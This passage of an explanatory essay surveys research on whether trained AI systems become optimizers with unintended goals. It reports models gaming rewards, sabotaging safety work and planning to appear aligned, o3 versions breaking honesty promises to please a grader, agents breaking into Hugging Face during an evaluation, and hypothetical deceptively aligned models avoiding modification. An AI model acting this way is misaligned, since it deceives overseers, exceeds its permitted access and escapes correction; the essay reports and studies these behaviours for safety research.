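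If selection has no fixed target, humans can't have abandoned one. Selection favored people who wanted sex, wanted children and looked after them, and most people still do. Limiting family size isn't new either. Foragers, for whom children were a burden, tended to have small families long before modern contraception, while farmers, who could put children to work, had larger ones. On this reading, people in rich cities who have few children may be responding to their circumstances much as their ancestors did. An AI selected for one consistent purpose might stick to it even more reliably.

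The moth example doesn't quite support this. Both changes of color happened because they helped moths survive and reproduce, so the underlying criterion was the same. Some AI training also has shifting targets in this sense. A Go program that learns by playing copies of itself may win with a trick while its opponents are weak, then have to drop the trick when they learn to counter it, although winning is rewarded throughout.

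A more basic reply is that the argument for possibility never required desires to change. In Yudkowsky's original story, the old desires persisted while their consequences changed. Broad desires such as curiosity and the fear of death can also lead to completely new behavior. For nearly all of history nobody could have set out to eradicate a disease, but once people learned how, smallpox disappeared within a few generations. An ancient healer would probably have recognized the motive and approved, so new behavior needn't be bad. Evolution doesn't show how far an AI's behavior would move from what its developers intended, or whether they would still approve of it.

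The underlying point doesn't depend on evolution, since a low loss in training doesn't show what a network will do in other situations. Even some people who dislike the analogy accept that a planner produced by selection can have goals that differ from the standard used to select it. They object to using evolution to estimate how often this will happen in AI, now that researchers can study AI models directly. Similarly, nobody with good information about the armies in a particular war would estimate its deaths from the average of all past wars.

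### Culture and the sudden jump

Pope mainly disputes the claim that an AI's abilities will jump as human abilities did. In most species, he argues, nearly everything an animal learns dies with it, and only a slight change in the genes carries over. Assuming only two updates a second, he estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. Then humans began to pass on what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 of it survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. The jump didn't require individual brains to improve suddenly, because they already learned quickly and had only lacked a way to pass on the results.

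Developers avoid this waste by putting most of their computation into one large model and keeping what it learns. To reproduce the human jump, they would have to run billions of steps of learning inside each step of an outer process, and delete the learner after each outer step. Pope compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" whose cars explode because they use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers have nothing to learn from the explosions. He thinks AI could advance quickly if AIs do AI research or gather their own training data, but he expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture and to leave time for experiments.

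Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, disputes the history in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* (2023). Animals pass on much without genes, through teaching, imitation, conditions in the womb and beaver dams. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10 percent of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches another monkey do the same, which seems like ample capacity for copying a parent. If our ancestors could already pass things on in these ways, gaining that ability can't have been the whole cause. Kulveit suggests the decisive event may have been the start of cultural evolution, in which ideas compete and spread. Perhaps our ancestors had the capacity for it all along and lacked one crucial invention. One reader objected that animals can't pass on general knowledge without symbolic language, but language might be such an invention and could have made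 a sudden difference.

Nobody knows which account is right. Human development was also more gradual than the phrase "sharp left turn" suggests. Our species appeared about 300,000 years ago and began farming about 12,000 years ago. That is quick compared with genetic change, but people hunted and gathered for thousands of generations in between.

Pope goes too far in saying that evolution provides no evidence. If civilization had taken millions of years to develop, and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness throughout, that would have been somewhat reassuring about AI. The actual history was the opposite, so it must be at least slightly worrying. AIs that do research or produce training data for their successors would also resemble humans who teach their children, as Pope partly accepts. And some learning in AI did vanish in the way he describes. Kulveit noted in 2023 that a user could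 explain something new to GPT-4, but it would no longer know it in another chat. A good way to keep such lessons might greatly speed up progress, but we can't tell from the human case by how much.

Kulveit still considers evolution and brains a reasonably good metaphor for a base optimizer and a mesa-optimizer. He adds that evolution kept brains "mostly aligned" in every species except ours. This makes it hard to estimate a probability from the human case. Of the three claims, evolution alone supports only the claim that trained AI systems could acquire goals of their own. Judging whether AI training is likely to produce such goals, and whether they would become apparent suddenly, requires evidence about AI.

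## How likely are AI systems to become optimizers with the wrong goals?

One argument that AI systems will probably have the wrong goals is that wrong goals outnumber the intended one. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training data often contains too little information to single out one goal, a problem they call unidentifiability. If a thousand objectives would earn the same score in training and the designers intended only one of them, the other 999 would each make a model pseudo-aligned. On this reasoning, most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will have the wrong goal.

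### Counting goals or weighing them

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalize. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs. Of the rules that label the training photographs correctly, far more give nonsense on new photographs than give the right answer. Somebody who treated all these rules as equally likely would expect the network to memorize its examples and fail on everything else. That assumption is mistaken, because networks usually label new photographs quite well.

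One reply to the counting argument is to weight each goal by how likely training is to find it. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the argument as working only if there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. If a thousand goals are equally likely, the intended one has a 0.1 percent chance. If training is instead 10,000 times as likely to find the intended goal as any particular wrong one, the chance rises to about 91 percent.

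Nobody knows the real weights. Networks generalize well on photographs partly because engineers spent decades finding methods that work, and there is no comparable record for goals. A single wrong goal could also outweigh the other 998 together. For example, "get a high score" is simple and fits the training data perfectly, even where scoring mistakes keep the intended goal from fitting.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks have goals separate from their behavior. Experiments can partly test this, but they have to distinguish any mesa-objective from what Hubinger and colleagues call a behavioral objective, the goal a network appears to pursue. Even a brick has a behavioral objective in a trivial sense, since it is very good at behaving like a brick. Researchers therefore have to examine a network's internals to find a mesa-objective.

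### Do trained networks search?

The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2025, two groups examined a type of network that learns the game by reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Each board was eight squares by eight, with four boxes. The network's core had three layers, which it ran three times per move. Nobody had programmed the network to search.

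Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple classifiers to read the network's internal activity. For each square, the classifiers could predict which way the agent would later push a box. The network also solved more levels when given extra time to compute before its first move. A classifier might pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues altered the activity to insert a different plan, and the agent often followed it.

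In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a version with about 1.3 million parameters. The network builds paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so another path can replace it.

This comes close to the 2019 definition of an optimizer, which requires an internal search and an explicit objective. The strength of the activity works rather like a score that determines which path survives. But neither group found a separate component that represents the network's goal, which may be built into the mechanism that starts paths at the targets. In any case, the goal is the one that training rewarded, so the network would be harmless even if it counts as a daemon.

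In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) found signs of planning in a less tidy setting, where agents had to explore an arena, remember where food was and survive. Simple recurrent networks, which take their own earlier activity as input, developed a memory for food patches and what the researchers call "implicit future planning". This is weaker evidence of search than a mechanism that has been traced.

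Nobody has mapped a search procedure inside a large language model in as much detail as in the Sokoban network. Language models do compare options in the reasoning they write out, which arguably counts as search. It is still unclear what objective, if any, they use to choose.

### Do they pursue goals nobody intended?

AI systems can learn the wrong goals, as Langosco and colleagues showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game, using levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still jumping over obstacles as skillfully as before. It had learned to go right, much as the agent in the red-door example might learn to seek red things. This behavior doesn't show that the agent was an optimizer, since an agent can run right without any internal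 search. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failures.

Language models can learn worse behavior. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) studied reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic where cheating was possible. For example, the model could write a program that exited early with a signal that made the tests appear to pass.

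The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. When Anthropic's researchers asked it to help with a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning contained plans to appear aligned. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chats but not in tasks where it acted on its own. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It still cheated, but the wider misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent.

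So how a model interprets cheating seems to affect what else it learns. We can learn more from the model's written reasoning than from its actions alone, but the reasoning doesn't directly show a mesa-objective. The researchers had also given the model knowledge of how to cheat, so the 12 percent figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary training produces models that commit sabotage.

### Testing for reward-seeking

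A model whose goal is to please its users will behave the same as one whose goal is a high score, as long as the scoring rewards what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

They train two copies of a model, each on a different set of thousands of invented memos, articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. A model that cares about its developers' wishes should follow the leadership in both cases, and a reward-seeking model should follow the grader. The documents need to put the two in conflict because, in early trials, models that learned one authority's preference often assumed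 that the others shared it.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please one of the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. They then tested versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of an RL run without safety training. In one task, the model must either keep a promise to be honest with a supervisor or break it to complete the work.

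| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the earlier version and multiplied them by about 68 in the later one. Across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the later versions also shifted more toward the grader's preference on average. In a separate experiment, training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

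These are strong results about behavior, but the trend varied between tests. Both sets of documents also made the earlier version break fewer promises than it did without them, perhaps because they drew its attention to honesty. The tested versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that the public used. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026), a participant in an AI safety course, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little of the relevant training, or the effect may depend on details of OpenAI's training.

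Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes training environments that are easy to cheat from ones that are not. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward, but this doesn't show that the model searches for whichever action the grader would score highest.

An incident in July 2026 also looked partly like reward-seeking. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. But Bronson Schoen, who worked on the o3 study, warned that some agents did not act as if each simply wanted reward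 for its own task. He thought those cases were the most important to understand.

### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Biologists have long had equations for how traits spread under selection, and in 2026 several groups applied similar ones to RL. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which relates the change in a trait's average level to the trait's covariance with success. Suppose a model gives two polite answers that score 0.8 and two blunt ones that score 0.6. The covariance between politeness and score is 0.05, so politeness will tend to spread even if the grader ignores manners and the polite answers scored higher for some other reason. In a small simulation in which the reward never depended directly on the trait, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common and those that correlated negatively became rarer.

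How fast a behavior spreads depends on how common it already is. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the rate is proportional to gπ(1 − π), where π is the share of outputs that show the behavior and g is its advantage in reward. With the same advantage, a behavior found in half of outputs changes about 25 times as fast as one found in 1 percent. A related equation, fitted on a single run, predicted reward gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. But these equations need the advantage as an input, and it is hard to know in advance how much reward a new kind of cheating will earn.

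In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues present Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring how much different training pressures affect how common a trait becomes. They predict that, with the same total computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

For example, if training consists of 100,000 attempts split evenly among 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced in 10,000 attempts. With 10,000 environments, that number falls to ten. Working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 100,000 attempts, however many environments there are. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, produced the same pattern. Enough variety in the environments could make reward-seeking prevail even if it started out very rare, and the variety required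 followed a roughly straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

The number of distinct situations, N, plays much the same role in the 2019 toy model, where variety also favored a general ability over tuning for particular situations. But that model covered only whether a network would search, while the newer argument is about which motives will spread.

Reward-seeking isn't the only strategy that works across many environments, however. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic does too. So does finding out what the user wants and doing it. Which general strategy becomes dominant depends on how common each one is at the start and how often they earn different rewards. Reward-seeking has little advantage if the grader never makes mistakes, but a reward-seeking model scores higher if the grader often accepts work that only looks right.

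More varied training may therefore discourage goals like "go right" while encouraging goals like "get reward". Moving the coin in a few levels stops "go right" from working, but no new environment can make "get reward" a losing strategy in training, because training selects for reward. Better graders could still help by making a system that seeks reward act the same way as one that pursues the intended goal.

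### Inner-aligned and still unsafe

A model that wants reward for its own sake doesn't fit Yudkowsky's picture of a daemon well. Humans and the daemon in his RAM example both pursue proxies far from the base objective, but this model wants something very close to it. By the 2019 definitions it could be inner-aligned, and the main failure would be in outer alignment.

Such a model could still be dangerous. It might deceive its users whenever the grader can't detect it, or try to take control of the process that assigns reward. It is unclear what it would do with no grader present. The experiments with o3 can't distinguish this model from one that seeks reward only as a means, perhaps to avoid modification until it can pursue another goal. That second model would be deceptively aligned, or what Christiano called a downstream daemon. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, because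 both do what they believe the grader rewards while somebody is watching.

### Are today's systems too weak or too narrow?

The two safeguards that engineers can apply to ordinary training now offer little assurance. One is to keep optimization pressure knowably too weak to create daemons, as Yudkowsky wanted. The Sokoban network learned to search by training on a simple puzzle game, so learning to search evidently doesn't require the resources of a leading AI company. Those companies use far more computation and, as Højmark and colleagues note, continue to expand reinforcement learning. The pressure may still be too weak to produce a powerful daemon with bad goals, but nobody can show that it is.

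The alternative was a narrow space of possible results, such as Yudkowsky's example of a three-layer network without recurrence. The Sokoban network is also tiny, with three layers in its core, but it is recurrent, and its small size did not stop it from learning to plan once it could loop. Large language models have many more layers, and their written reasoning gives them a loop too.

### How researchers judged the risk in 2026

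Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on both Sokoban studies, is among the optimists. He told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that he had left his AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks models come to understand human values well through pretraining on human text, and that progress is smooth enough for developers to fail many times and learn from their failures. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

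Others agree about today's models but worry more about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger called most current language models "pretty well aligned" and said he would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical person, but he remained very worried about future systems. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told the publication Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thinks the risk from misalignment could fall to 7 percent with international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

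These percentages measure different outcomes under different assumptions, and none is the probability that training will produce a mesa-optimizer with the wrong goal. A model could have the wrong goal and never gain much power. People could also lose control of AI because of a badly chosen reward, even without inner misalignment.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* instead compares the work alignment requires with the work that went into past engineering projects. Its author is less worried than before because of how language models turned out, but estimates that alignment is perhaps 10 to 20 percent done. Rough figures supplied by AI models put the effort so far at 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, compared with about 3.5 million for the rocketry that led to the Moon landings. The author expects the remaining work to be harder than making steam engines safe and probably easier than the Moon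 program.

Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares object to the form of their argument as well as its conclusion. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that they offer no testable theory of why trained AI would have alien preferences. The RL studies partly answer this objection, because they test predictions that can fail, as the attempt with Olmo 3 did. Apollo Research now prioritizes such work over testing current models, which it thinks can't show what the next generation will do. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists among its central open questions whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail.
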